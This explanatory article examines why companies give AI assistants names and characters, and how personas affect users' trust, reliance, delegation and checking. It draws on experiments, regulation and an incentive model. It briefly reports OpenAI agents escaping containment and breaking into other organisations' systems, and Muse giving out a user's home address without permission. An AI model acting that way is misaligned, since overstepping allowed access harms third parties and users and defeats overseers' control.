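# Named and characterful AI assistants: why companies build them, and how they affect users' trust, delegation and checking

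## What is a persona-branded assistant, and what does overseeing one involve?

A persona-branded AI assistant is software that its maker presents as a character. Most such assistants run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. The model answers questions and writes documents or computer code. If a user connects it to email, files or a web browser, it can also act in them, and the industry calls it an agent. The persona adds a name, a face, a voice and a manner of speaking. Apple was selling Siri this way long before language models worked well, and by late 2026 companies were giving names and faces to agents that keep working after the user has closed the window.

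A persona could affect whether people buy an assistant, how much they say they trust it, whether they follow its advice, what they permit it to do, and whether they catch its mistakes. People often mistake evidence about one of these effects for evidence about another. A cheerful mascot might sell many subscriptions without making anyone less careful, or it might make users less careful without increasing sales.

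### The parts of a persona

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use "anthropomimesis" to mean deliberately adding human-like cues to a machine. Their examples include names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person speech. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* gives a similar list for chatbots, which includes avatars and gestures. Commercial products add a job title, such as "analyst" or "sales representative", and a temperament that the company trains into the model.

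A company could change an assistant's name, mascot or job title without changing the underlying model, so any effect on the quality of users' decisions would have to come from how users respond to the change. Temperament is different because training a model to be warm or playful changes the text it produces, which may make its answers better or worse. In an experiment that compares a friendly assistant with a plain one, it is easy to confuse the effect of different answers with the effect of users responding differently to friendliness.

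Products on sale in 2026 range from nearly bare tools to full characters. When OpenAI (2026) announced Presence, a product for running agents inside businesses, it described the agents by their functions, which are to answer questions, resolve issues, take approved actions and escalate. Codex, the same company's coding tool, has slightly more character because it offers an animated "pet" that shows the agent's progress on the desktop. The pets are optional, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI turns agent status into a visible desktop layer*. Siri has a name and a voice but no face. Anthropic's Claude has a human first name and a temperament that the company deliberately trains.

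OpenAI's dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, are at the character end of the scale. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes them as colourful, fuzzy figures that users can name. The faces reminded Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, more of Microsoft's blob-like Copilot character than of Meta's rival agent Muse. Siegler adds that users can swap the face for a simple "O". The same agent, with the same abilities and access to a user's accounts, can therefore be at two points on the scale. Few chat products are at the bare end, because nearly all refer to themselves as "I".

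### Why people respond socially to machines

All of this describes the design, whereas anthropomorphism happens when a user attributes human traits, such as intentions or feelings, to a thing that may not have them. Freire and colleagues separate the two, which is useful because either can occur without the other. One customer may find a mascot silly and treat the software as software, while another may confide in a program with hardly any human-like cues.

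The classic case of such confiding involves ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence back as a question or prompt, so a mention of a mother might draw a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Researchers now call it the "ELIZA effect" when users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify.

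Scholars disagree about whether modern systems are a different case from ELIZA. According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone wears off quickly with ELIZA but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can lose accuracy over long conversations, and that even a model that stayed consistent would not prove users right about its mind. Better performance might just strengthen the illusion. The practical difficulty for a person supervising a model is much the same on either view, because a current model's replies rarely break the impression of talking to someone, whereas ELIZA's clumsy replies soon did.

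In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, at Stanford, built a research programme on reactions like these, under the slogan "computers are social actors". *Mobile Health Interventions* describes one of the best-known experiments. A computer taught participants a series of facts and tested them. Some participants then rated its performance on the same computer, some on a different computer in another room, and others on paper. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, but in interviews afterwards participants denied having been polite to it. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* summarises other experiments in this tradition, which found that people preferred computers that flattered them and cooperated more with a computer on their own colour team than with one on the other team.

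Assigning a computer to the blue team gives it only a minimal persona. If that is enough to change how people behave, then people respond somewhat socially to an assistant even before a company brands it, so a fair test of a persona has to compare it with a plain version of the same assistant.

The findings may also be out of date. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* argues that the original participants used computers daily, but mostly for word processing and email, so a computer that behaved socially was new to them. The paper makes a similar point about later studies that did find the effect, such as one with a voice-activated navigation system in 2005 and one with Amazon's Alexa. The paper is about desktop computers, and people may well respond differently to a talkative agent with a face. But if novelty accounts for part of the response, a twenty-minute experiment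 with a character will overstate its effect on someone who has used it for six months.

In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain why anthropomorphism varies so much between people and situations. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind. People understand humans better than anything else, so they use that knowledge when an object looks or acts a little like a human. The second is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which makes people more inclined to explain a machine in human terms when it behaves unpredictably. The third is the need for company, which should make lonely people readier to see a device as a companion. Persona branding acts most directly on the first factor. It has less influence on how predictable the agent is and none on how lonely the customer was to begin with, so the theory predicts that the same mascot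 will affect different buyers quite differently.

The way language models are presented can lead people to see more of a mind in them without trusting them more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. Participants then rated how far such models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions and feeling tired. On a seven-point scale, the companion group averaged 2.76 and the others 2.40. Yet the tool group trusted the models' outputs more than the companion group did (4.77 versus 4.31). The videos were about language models in general, not features of a product, so the result does not transfer directly to a mascot.

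### Trust, reliance, delegation and oversight

Trust is a belief or feeling that the assistant will serve the user well, while reliance is the act of following its answer or letting its action stand. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that taking the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but decide that a particular recommendation is wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system.

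In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some of the rest is surely measurement noise, and some likely reflects other reasons for relying on AI, such as saving time and reducing workload, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists alongside trust. A survey showing that customers trust a named assistant more is therefore weak evidence about what they do with its answers.

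Delegation means giving an assistant a task or standing permission to act. Ibrahim and colleagues count inappropriate delegation as a form of overreliance, along with accepting wrong outputs. There is a case for keeping the two separate, because someone who lets an agent send email on their behalf is judging messages that don't exist yet, while someone who accepts an answer has at least seen it.

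User oversight is whatever people do to keep control of the assistant. For a dot, OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what it can do on its own, review its work, give feedback or change its direction, and pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has separate headings for access and permissions and for reviewing and approving actions. One use OpenAI suggests is having a dot prepare a presentation from data and customer feedback and update the slides as new information arrives. The user has to decide which files the dot may open and whether it may send the slides to anyone. They also have to check the figures on the slides against the source, both at first and after each update, and correct or stop the work if something is wrong.

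Reviewing is dull and ongoing, so it requires more effort than setting a permission, which takes a minute and happens once. A user can easily set strict permissions and then not open the spreadsheet again, and anyone who measured only the permissions would call that user careful.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error, which the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished in the 1990s in research that drew on automated cockpits.

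An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code containing a security hole, despite having the expertise to reject it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose an assistant summarises the risks in a contract but leaves out a penalty clause. The user would have found the clause by reading the contract, but relied on the summary because it looked complete.

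Researchers can count errors of commission fairly easily because they can check whether a person accepted a wrong output. Errors of omission leave less evidence. They probably matter more as assistants take over longer jobs, because a user who hears from an agent only when it has something to report must either assume that silence means nothing is wrong or redo the work.

Users can also rely on an assistant too little. In a 1997 typology that Ibrahim and colleagues adopt, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and insufficient reliance "disuse". Making an assistant so unappealing that everyone ignored it would eliminate misuse, but users would also lose the benefit of its correct answers.

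### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

A good measure therefore has to register both failures. The nearest thing to a standard comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The user answers a question alone, sees the assistant's advice, and answers again. The measure consists of two rates, and both ignore every case in which the user's first answer and the advice agreed:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the user switches to the right answer, out of all cases in which the user was wrong and the advice was right.
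- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the user keeps the right answer, out of all cases in which the user was right and the advice was wrong.

A perfect score is 100% on both. Hardly anyone will reach it, because some of an assistant's errors follow no pattern a user could detect.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten used this approach. Another ten used an older one, which measures only whether users end up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The older approach cannot distinguish users the assistant persuaded from users who already had the same answer.

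*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* refers to evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The two rates can't detect this because they leave out cases of agreement. They also don't suit delegated work. A person who asks a dot for a finished presentation never writes a first version to compare it with, and an omission involves no advice to accept or refuse. Even for plain advice, as Schemmer and colleagues concede, making people commit to an answer first may itself reduce overreliance, so people in laboratory studies may be more careful than everyday users.

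An invented example shows how the rates work. Marta, who works in accounts, must judge whether each of 100 invoices is genuine or fake. Alone, she gets 60 right, and her assistant gets 70 right. Both are right on 40 invoices and both are wrong on 10. Only the assistant is right on 30, and only Marta is right on 20.

At first Marta is wary. She changes her answer on 15 of the 30 invoices where she should, so her relative AI reliance is 50%. She keeps her answer on 16 of the 20 where she should, so her relative self-reliance is 80%. Her final score is 40 + 15 + 16 = 71, where the 40 are the invoices that she and the assistant both got right. Under the older method, she would be recorded as rejecting wrong advice on only 16 of 30 invoices, because that method counts the 10 that both got wrong as overreliance, even though the assistant changed nothing on those.

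Now the company gives the assistant a friendly name and a face. The model stays the same, but Marta trusts it more and defers to it more often when she disagrees with it.

| | Invoices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta wrong, advice right: she switches | 30 | 15 (50%) | 24 (80%) |
| Marta right, advice wrong: she holds firm | 20 | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| Both right | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
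| **Correct final answers** | **100** | **71** | **72** |

Marta's relative AI reliance has gone up and her relative self-reliance has gone down. Her overall score has barely moved, so a manager who looked only at that would think the redesign was harmless, or perhaps slightly helpful. But the assistant now leads her to abandon a correct answer 12 times in 100, up from 4. If approving a fake invoice costs far more than querying a genuine one, the redesign could be expensive.

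The result also depends on how good the assistant is. If the numbers were swapped in another batch, Marta would be right and the assistant wrong on 30 invoices, and the reverse would be true on 20. She would score 70 alone, 74 with her old, wary habits, and 68 with her new, trusting ones, so with the trusting habits she would do better without any advice. She could not tell from the persona that this batch was different.

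Marta needs to get better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. On the original batch, switching on 24 of the 30 and holding firm on 16 of the 20 would bring her to 80. Extra trust does not get her there, because it makes her more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether or not it is right.

The same pattern appears more weakly in real data. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier, and paid them a small bonus for each correct decision. Half saw only the advice, and half also saw which words had driven it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases (relative AI reliance) and resisted wrong advice in about 72% (relative self-reliance). Participants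 who reported more trust switched to correct advice more often and resisted wrong advice less often. Both relationships were statistically clear but small, with standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05. The researchers measured trust only after the task and did not manipulate it, so the study cannot establish that trust caused the difference. One of their four trust questions asked whether the AI would keep the participant's "best interests in mind", a belief that a likeable character might well encourage.

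A change in presentation can also make people better at accepting correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the features behind the AI's decision. They were also worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, and the drop in resisting wrong advice (relative self-reliance) could be anywhere from 1% to about 25%.

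## Why do companies give assistants names and characters?

A persona could help sell an assistant when a customer first notices it, tries it, decides whether to keep using it, or decides whether to connect an email account or a credit card. Companies seldom say which of these they have in mind, so anyone studying their motives has to infer them from launch statements, what designers and brand consultants say, and how each product makes money.

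### Standing out among similar models

When rival models perform about equally well, the model is a weak reason to choose one assistant over another. Siegler (2026), in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, makes roughly this point about Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Siegler argues that several companies now have great models, so the product built on top is what matters. The product designer Polat (2026), in *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, finds nothing fundamentally new in Muse. Its components had existed in other agents for over a year, and Polat attributes the excitement to design, marketing and an advertising-based business model.

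A character gives people something to remember and talk about, and gives companies something to advertise. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, that it is easier to ask a friend whether they have met a dot than to explain what an AI agent is. Meta's Muse has a fuzzy, rosy-cheeked mascot called Jolly. InternetUA's *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a life-size Jolly dancing with the audience at a Meta conference and appearing in television advertisements. Spotify and GitHub posted their own versions of Jolly to announce that their services work with Muse, which gave Meta some free publicity. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry who runs a PR firm, told Sataua that the mascots are "entirely marketing" and exist so that journalists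 will write about AI's cute new face, which Sataua acknowledged having just done.

Mascots are easy to copy, though. OpenAI unveiled dots three weeks after Muse appeared, and Siegler thought they looked most like Grok Bot, a third company's character. Anthropic has an orange pixel crab called Clawd, which an employee made in 2024 to demonstrate what the product could do. When several companies have friendly mascots, customers go back to comparing the products.

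In 2023 Meta released chatbots modelled on celebrities such as Tom Brady and Paris Hilton, while OpenAI's were then plainer and more practical. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Announces Bigger, Badder, and Weirder Chatbots* treated OpenAI's approach partly as market positioning and partly as a response to ethicists who worried about users personifying the software.

### Getting people to try it

Many potential customers are afraid of AI. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,300 consumers for the Wall Street Journal, more than half agreed that AI is an existential threat to society, and almost 70% worried that it could replace people at work. Allen Adamson, a branding consultant quoted by InternetUA, argues that it is hard to be afraid of something cute.

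Wright (2026) notes in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid* that OpenAI had spent months dealing with reports of its agents escaping containment and breaking into other organisations' systems. On 28 September 2026 it cancelled the release of its next model over safety concerns, and the next day it presented five colourful characters with names like Todd and Felipe. The timing is weak evidence that OpenAI created the characters to calm people's fears, because a company can't design and build a product like dots overnight. Siegler prefers cute AI to the industry's habit of warning that its products might end the world.

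People may also avoid agents because they don't know how to use one. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises no learning curve and says that talking to Muse works just like messaging another person. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes this as a bet that people will adopt agents that are simpler to use and that they can trust. Most people have some idea how to ask an assistant for help but don't know how to configure a virtual machine. A persona lets them use what they already know about people, which is the first factor in Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory of anthropomorphism. But they may carry over too much. A human assistant who has booked ten trips correctly probably won't make a gross mistake on the eleventh, but this is a less safe assumption about software.

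Muse is free for most uses, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). People may try Muse because it is free, so the number who try it can't by itself show that the mascot worked.

### Keeping users who have grown attached

OpenAI and Meta both advertise agents that get better the longer a customer keeps them. OpenAI says that a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking. Meta says that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and that it remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. A customer who moves to a rival has to teach the new agent all of this again. This makes switching harder, and would do so even if the agent had no name or face.

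A persona may also make customers reluctant to abandon a character they have named and dressed. bdnews24.com's *Cute AI mascots* (2026) cites a 2024 marketing study which found that users form stronger attachments to AI agents that look baby-like and whimsical. The researchers openly encouraged marketers to take advantage of this, but fondness for a mascot does not necessarily lead customers to renew a subscription.

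Meta has kept adding to Muse's character. In November 2026 it introduced a voice and expressive avatars, announced in *Give Your Muse a Voice* (Meta, 2026). On 3 December it began selling a physical version, which *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (Meta, 2026) presents as a new way to talk to the agent. Cool Hunting's *Slow Is Smooth* (2026) describes a keychain-sized companion with a small touchscreen and a fingerprint sensor that wakes the agent. The device displays the user's own Muse character and costs $299, according to *Muse Charm launches in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta says it made the device so that people can reach Muse when they are away from a phone or computer. That is a good reason, but someone who has spent $299 on a device made for one company's agent also has a new reason to stay with that agent.

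OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's temperament. Roth's *OpenAI Adds Personality Customization Options to ChatGPT* describes settings for how warm and enthusiastic the assistant is, and for how often it uses emoji, headers and lists. These settings change the assistant's answers rather than its appearance. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* makes a general case for such choices, with the examples of a scientist who wants ChatGPT to behave like a lab assistant and a person who might prefer a supportive tone while caring for an elderly relative.

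Adjustable settings also protect the company from user backlash. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, making it more personal, with fewer gratuitous emoji, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that even subtle changes of tone can trigger a backlash. Users who have grown attached to a character may well object when the company changes it. If they can choose the temperament themselves, OpenAI doesn't have to find one that suits everybody.

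### Making people comfortable with giving access

An agent can do little more than a chatbot unless it can open a user's email or pay for things. In one use that OpenAI advertises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. It can only do this if it knows what the user bought and where.

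Revenue may also depend on access. Muse carries no advertising, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company is exploring ways to earn money from commerce. That would require people to let Muse shop for them, and many don't want to. In a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% of respondents said they would not share their card details, and only 31% would outsource shopping to an agent even if it understood their taste and purchase history.

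Joseph thinks a cute character could help because consumers may infer that a friendly-looking agent is safe. *Tech Companies Roll Out Cuddly Mascots to Ease AI Anxiety* (Lee, 2026) quotes a similar view from the Wall Street Journal, that the aim is to make assistants more "approachable, distinct and trustworthy". Both are outsiders' interpretations. Meta itself cites security measures when it argues that people can safely connect their accounts: each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a separate agent called Sentinel controls what reaches the internet, and Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, judges that this architecture "is doing most of the persuading". Constantin adds that Meta plans a version that even Meta can't see inside, but until it arrives, the promise to keep conversations away from the advertising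 systems is only a policy, which Meta could change.

Meta did not answer Sataua's questions about Jolly's design, but OpenAI did explain its dots. Its designers wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work. The company said that distinct names and appearances help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and that animation shows when an agent is busy. Users don't have to pick a character or a name to get started. If OpenAI is right, parts of the persona could help with oversight, since someone who can see that an agent is still working knows not to send the slides yet. But a coloured label and a progress bar would do the same jobs without a character.

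### Apple's opposite course

In September 2026 Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that the new Siri was "not designed to be your friend". *Cute AI mascots* describes the updated assistant as more stripped back, more greyscale and resistant to long conversations. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, had said in June that Apple did not design Siri to be sycophantic and that it would resist attempts at romance (Moon, 2026, *Apple says Siri AI won't suck up to you*).

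Apple still gives Siri a name and a voice, but it has decided not to market Siri as a friend. Apple probably loses less by this than OpenAI or Meta would. It earns most of its money from devices, and Siri comes with the phone, so Apple doesn't have to persuade anyone to download it. The phone also already holds the owner's calendar and, often, their payment cards. An impersonal assistant also stands out now that competing assistants are so friendly.

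### A small model of the incentive

A simple model shows when a company would want a stronger persona than is good for its users. It is an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Suppose a provider can choose a persona strength *p* from 0, a bare tool, to 10, a full character with a face, a voice and a warm temperament. It chooses *p* to maximise

*r·n(p) − s·L(p)*

*n(p)* is the number of users the provider gains from the persona, and *r* is the profit on each. *L(p)* is the users' total loss from errors they fail to check because of the persona. The provider bears a share *s* of that loss through refunds, lawsuits or lost customers.

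Let *r* be $10 a year. Let *n(p)* be 20*p* − *p*² thousand users, so that each increase in persona attracts fewer new users than the last. Let *L(p)* be 40*p*² thousand dollars, so that losses grow at an increasing rate, because there are more users and each of them checks less. The provider's net gain, in thousands of dollars, is then 200*p* − 10*p*² − 40*sp*². It is highest at *p* = 10/(1 + 4*s*), where a little more persona would add as much cost as revenue.

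| Share of the loss the provider bears (*s*) | Persona strength it chooses (*p*) | Users gained | Users' total loss | Provider's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100,000 | $4.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 5% | 8.3 | 97,000 | $2.8 million | $0.83 million |
| 25% | 5 | 75,000 | $1.0 million | $0.50 million |
| 100% | 2 | 36,000 | $0.16 million | $0.20 million |

Suppose a provider at persona strength 5 is deciding whether to move to 6. The stronger persona would bring in 9,000 more users, worth $90,000, and cost users another $440,000 in unchecked errors. A provider that bears 5% of that loss would pay $22,000, so it moves to 6, while one that bears 25% would pay $110,000, so it stays at 5. Even a provider that bears the whole loss chooses some persona, because in this example the first increases in strength attract many users and do little harm.

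Reputation can raise *s* without court action. Muse reportedly gave out one user's home address without his permission, according to Wright, and stories like that may put off future customers. Competition can also raise *s*, because the provider loses next year's $10 if a disappointed user switches to a competitor. If the two together raised *s* from 5% to 25%, the provider would cut its persona from 8.3 to 5.

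But competition can also make an appealing persona more valuable. Suppose customers have several agents to choose from and often pick one for its looks, so that each level of persona gains twice as many users as before. With *s* at 25% and the losses unchanged, the provider would go back up to a persona level of 6.7. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether customers compare agents' reliability, which weakens personas, or their appearance, which may strengthen them.

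A worse problem is that companies lose reputation and customers only over errors that somebody notices. A user who never learns that a contract summary left out a penalty clause won't complain about it or cancel a subscription. If a persona makes people check less, they will discover fewer mistakes, and *s* may fall as *L* rises. Market pressure is therefore likely to reduce embarrassing errors much more than unnoticed ones.

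Sometimes a third party bears part of the loss. Muse can pay through Link, a Stripe payment service that covers damaged or lost items and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. This reduces what users lose from bad purchases, but it gives Meta no extra reason to be careful unless Meta shares the cost.

The model assumes that personas attract users and that they make people check less. Neither assumption is obviously true. If a persona has no effect on checking, the provider might as well choose 10 whatever the value of *s*. If customers find the character irritating beyond some point, the provider will stop there even when it bears none of the loss.

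### What pushes the other way

Assistant characters have already irritated some people. Fear (2026), in *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, found the Muse avatar infantilising. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, criticised OpenAI and Meta for using mascots that look made for children, and TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?* reported alarm among child-safety experts. Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter worries more broadly that people relate to AI agents much as they do to fictional characters, and so may find the agents convincing even when they are unreliable. It is unclear how much these criticisms matter commercially, because the critics may not be the customers. Microsoft's Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Office, is a better warning for product managers because many of the people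 who disliked it were its users.

Companies' liability has grown, but mostly for harm to minors. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors toward self-harm, and that Texas filed its own suit nine days later. In August, a New Mexico court had ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, in a case about its social apps. These cases give companies a strong reason to be careful with children, but much less reason to protect an adult who overlooks a wrong figure in a presentation. That adult may also have clicked "approve", which would make it awkward to blame the provider.

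Business customers are better able to hold a provider accountable for errors because they can measure how often an agent fails, negotiate a contract and change supplier. When OpenAI introduced Presence, it told enterprises that the challenge was to make agents reliable enough for valuable work without giving up control. Yet OpenAI also offers organisations specialist versions of its playful dots, and has switched dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. Siegler thought the product seemed an uneasy mix of work and play. Employees who have to check the work see the character every day, even if the person who signs the contract may care only about error rates.

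Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Companies that use mascots can comply easily because people are unlikely to mistake a fluffy purple character for a human. The article does not limit how lovable a company can make the character.

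Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which it calls "automation bias"), override their output and stop them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so the article could cover a named "recruiter" agent but generally not one that books holidays. It doesn't restrict personas, though a provider whose character made overseers careless might struggle to show that its design complied. The Act originally set August 2026 for these duties too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and credit.

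In the United States, New York and California enacted child-safety laws for AI in October 2026, according to Mills. China's proposed rules address character more directly. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They could not make psychological control or addiction a design goal. An agent that only books flights might be exempt, even if it has a cuddly character, because the draft's definition depends on emotional interaction.

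## Do names and personalities make people buy or comply?

Companies that give an assistant a character hope customers will respond to it. One way to test this is to randomly give customers either a human-like bot or a plain one, then count how many in each group complete a sale or agree to a request. Researchers have run several such experiments with real customers, mostly using simple bots that work for a shop or a dispatcher. These experiments measure whether people go along with a company's bot, not whether they would pay for an assistant of their own.

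### Selling old clothes to a chatbot

For *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020) worked with an American retailer that buys second-hand women's clothes. They built a Facebook Messenger chatbot that asked customers what they wanted to sell and made a cash offer. If a customer accepted, the bot asked for a name, address and phone number and produced a shipping label. The researchers counted a sale as complete when the customer obtained the label.

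The bot could have up to three human-like features, and the researchers randomised each separately. One was a joke told just before the offer. Another was a delay before each reply, as if somebody were typing at 70 words a minute. The third, which they called social presence, combined a human first name, casual language, a typing indicator and read receipts. The plain bot introduced itself as "an automated service bot", while the named bot might begin "Hi I'm Teddy".

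In the last six weeks of 2018, 323 customers started a conversation. Of those who got the plain bot, 2.6% completed the sale. The rate was 6.7 percentage points higher with one feature, 5.0 points higher with two and 10.8 points higher with all three. The rate with all three was about five times the plain bot's, but this comparison is based on very few sales, roughly one among 43 customers with the plain bot and six among 44 with the full set. The data are compatible with the full set raising the rate by anywhere from almost nothing to 22 points.

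The researchers therefore ran a simpler experiment in the summer of 2019, in which 546 customers got either the plain bot or the one with social presence. Completed sales were about 5 points higher with social presence (p = 0.046). If social presence did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large in nearly one experiment out of twenty. The second result makes a real effect more likely, but small studies that barely reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects, so the true effect is probably smaller than 5 points.

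Neither experiment isolates the name, because Teddy also chatted more casually and appeared to type. When Schanke and colleagues estimated the features separately in the first experiment, the joke raised completed sales by 6.7 points. Social presence raised them by 1.8 points and delays lowered them by 1.2, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero, so the retailer might have got most of the benefit from a nameless bot that told a joke.

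The researchers came closer to testing the effect of a name in a small follow-up with 52 paid online workers. Everyone used the bot with all the human-like features, but half saw it labeled "Customer Service Chatbot" instead of a human name. People liked the labeled version better, though the evidence is weak with so few participants (p < 0.10). The researchers suspect that people soon notice that Teddy is a machine and feel misled. If so, the problem is that a human name implies the bot is a person, and a name that people don't take for a person's, like Siri, may not cause it.

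### Friendlier bot, harder bargain

The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and the researchers varied this at random. Each extra dollar per item raised completed sales by about 15 points when the bot had all three human-like features, but the size of the offer made no clear difference with the plain bot.

Schanke and colleagues think people judge an offer from a human-like bot as they would judge one from a person, who might be trying to take advantage of them. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. In some, people rejected low offers more often when a human made them than when a computer did. Another experiment found the opposite, so Schanke and colleagues' explanation is plausible but not established.

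Customers' sensitivity to price limits what a company can gain from a persona. By the study's estimates, the advantage of the full set of features disappears once the offer falls about 52 cents below the average. Both numbers behind that calculation are imprecise, but it suggests that a retailer could not easily use a charming bot to pay people less. The human-like cues also seem to have made customers more attentive to the offer. This may not carry over to checking an assistant's work, because an offer is a single number that anyone can judge at a glance.

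Customers also gave the human-like bot more personal information. With the plain bot, 9.3% gave the dimensions of their box, 4.7% their address and 2.3% their legal name. With the bot that had all three human-like features, about 16% gave each of these, so nobody seems to have dropped out as the questions became more personal. These percentages represent only a handful of people, and the researchers call the finding exploratory. If it holds up, it matters to companies whose agents need access to email and bank cards, although a shipping address is much less sensitive.

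The journal version of the paper, *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (2021), keeps the conclusions about sales, price and personal information.

### Phone calls to truck drivers

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a much larger experiment on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform whose voice bot phones truck drivers to offer them loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to six versions of the call. Some versions had interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", some had fillers such as "so, um", and some had both. In two versions, the bot said at the start that it was an AI.

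The table shows approximate rates, calculated from the estimates in Xu and colleagues' online appendix. The estimates adjust for the truck, the load and the driver's history of calls. "Interested" means the driver showed an intention to take the load.

| Version of the call | Driver responded | Driver was interested |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no announcement | 85.0% | 35.4% |
| Plain, announced as AI | 73.9% | 36.2% |
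| Interjections, no announcement | 90.6% | 45.5% |
| Fillers, no announcement | 92.3% | 55.1% |
| Both, no announcement | 92.3% | 48.7% |
| Both, announced as AI | 86.8% | 50.4% |

Announcing the bot cut responses by about 11 points. A human-like manner offset this drop, so the bot that said "um" and admitted to being an AI did about as well as the plain bot that didn't disclose it. But the human-like bot still got 5.5 points more responses when it made no announcement. The announcement didn't reduce drivers' interest in the load.

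For a company that must tell people they are dealing with an AI, as the EU's AI Act generally requires, only the two versions with an announcement are relevant. Of those two, the version with the human-like manner raised responses by about 13 points and interest by about 14 compared with the other. These are large effects in a large sample, and they are hard to attribute to deception because the bot had just identified itself as an AI. Some drivers may have missed the announcement, though, because the bot then called itself "the dispatcher" in every version.

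Xu and colleagues tested a fairly narrow change in manner of speaking, and did not vary a name, a face or a temperament. Adding more human-like cues did not always help, since drivers showed more interest with fillers alone than with fillers and interjections together. The business value is uncertain because the platform usually offers each order to about ten drivers, so an extra interested driver does not necessarily mean an extra delivery.

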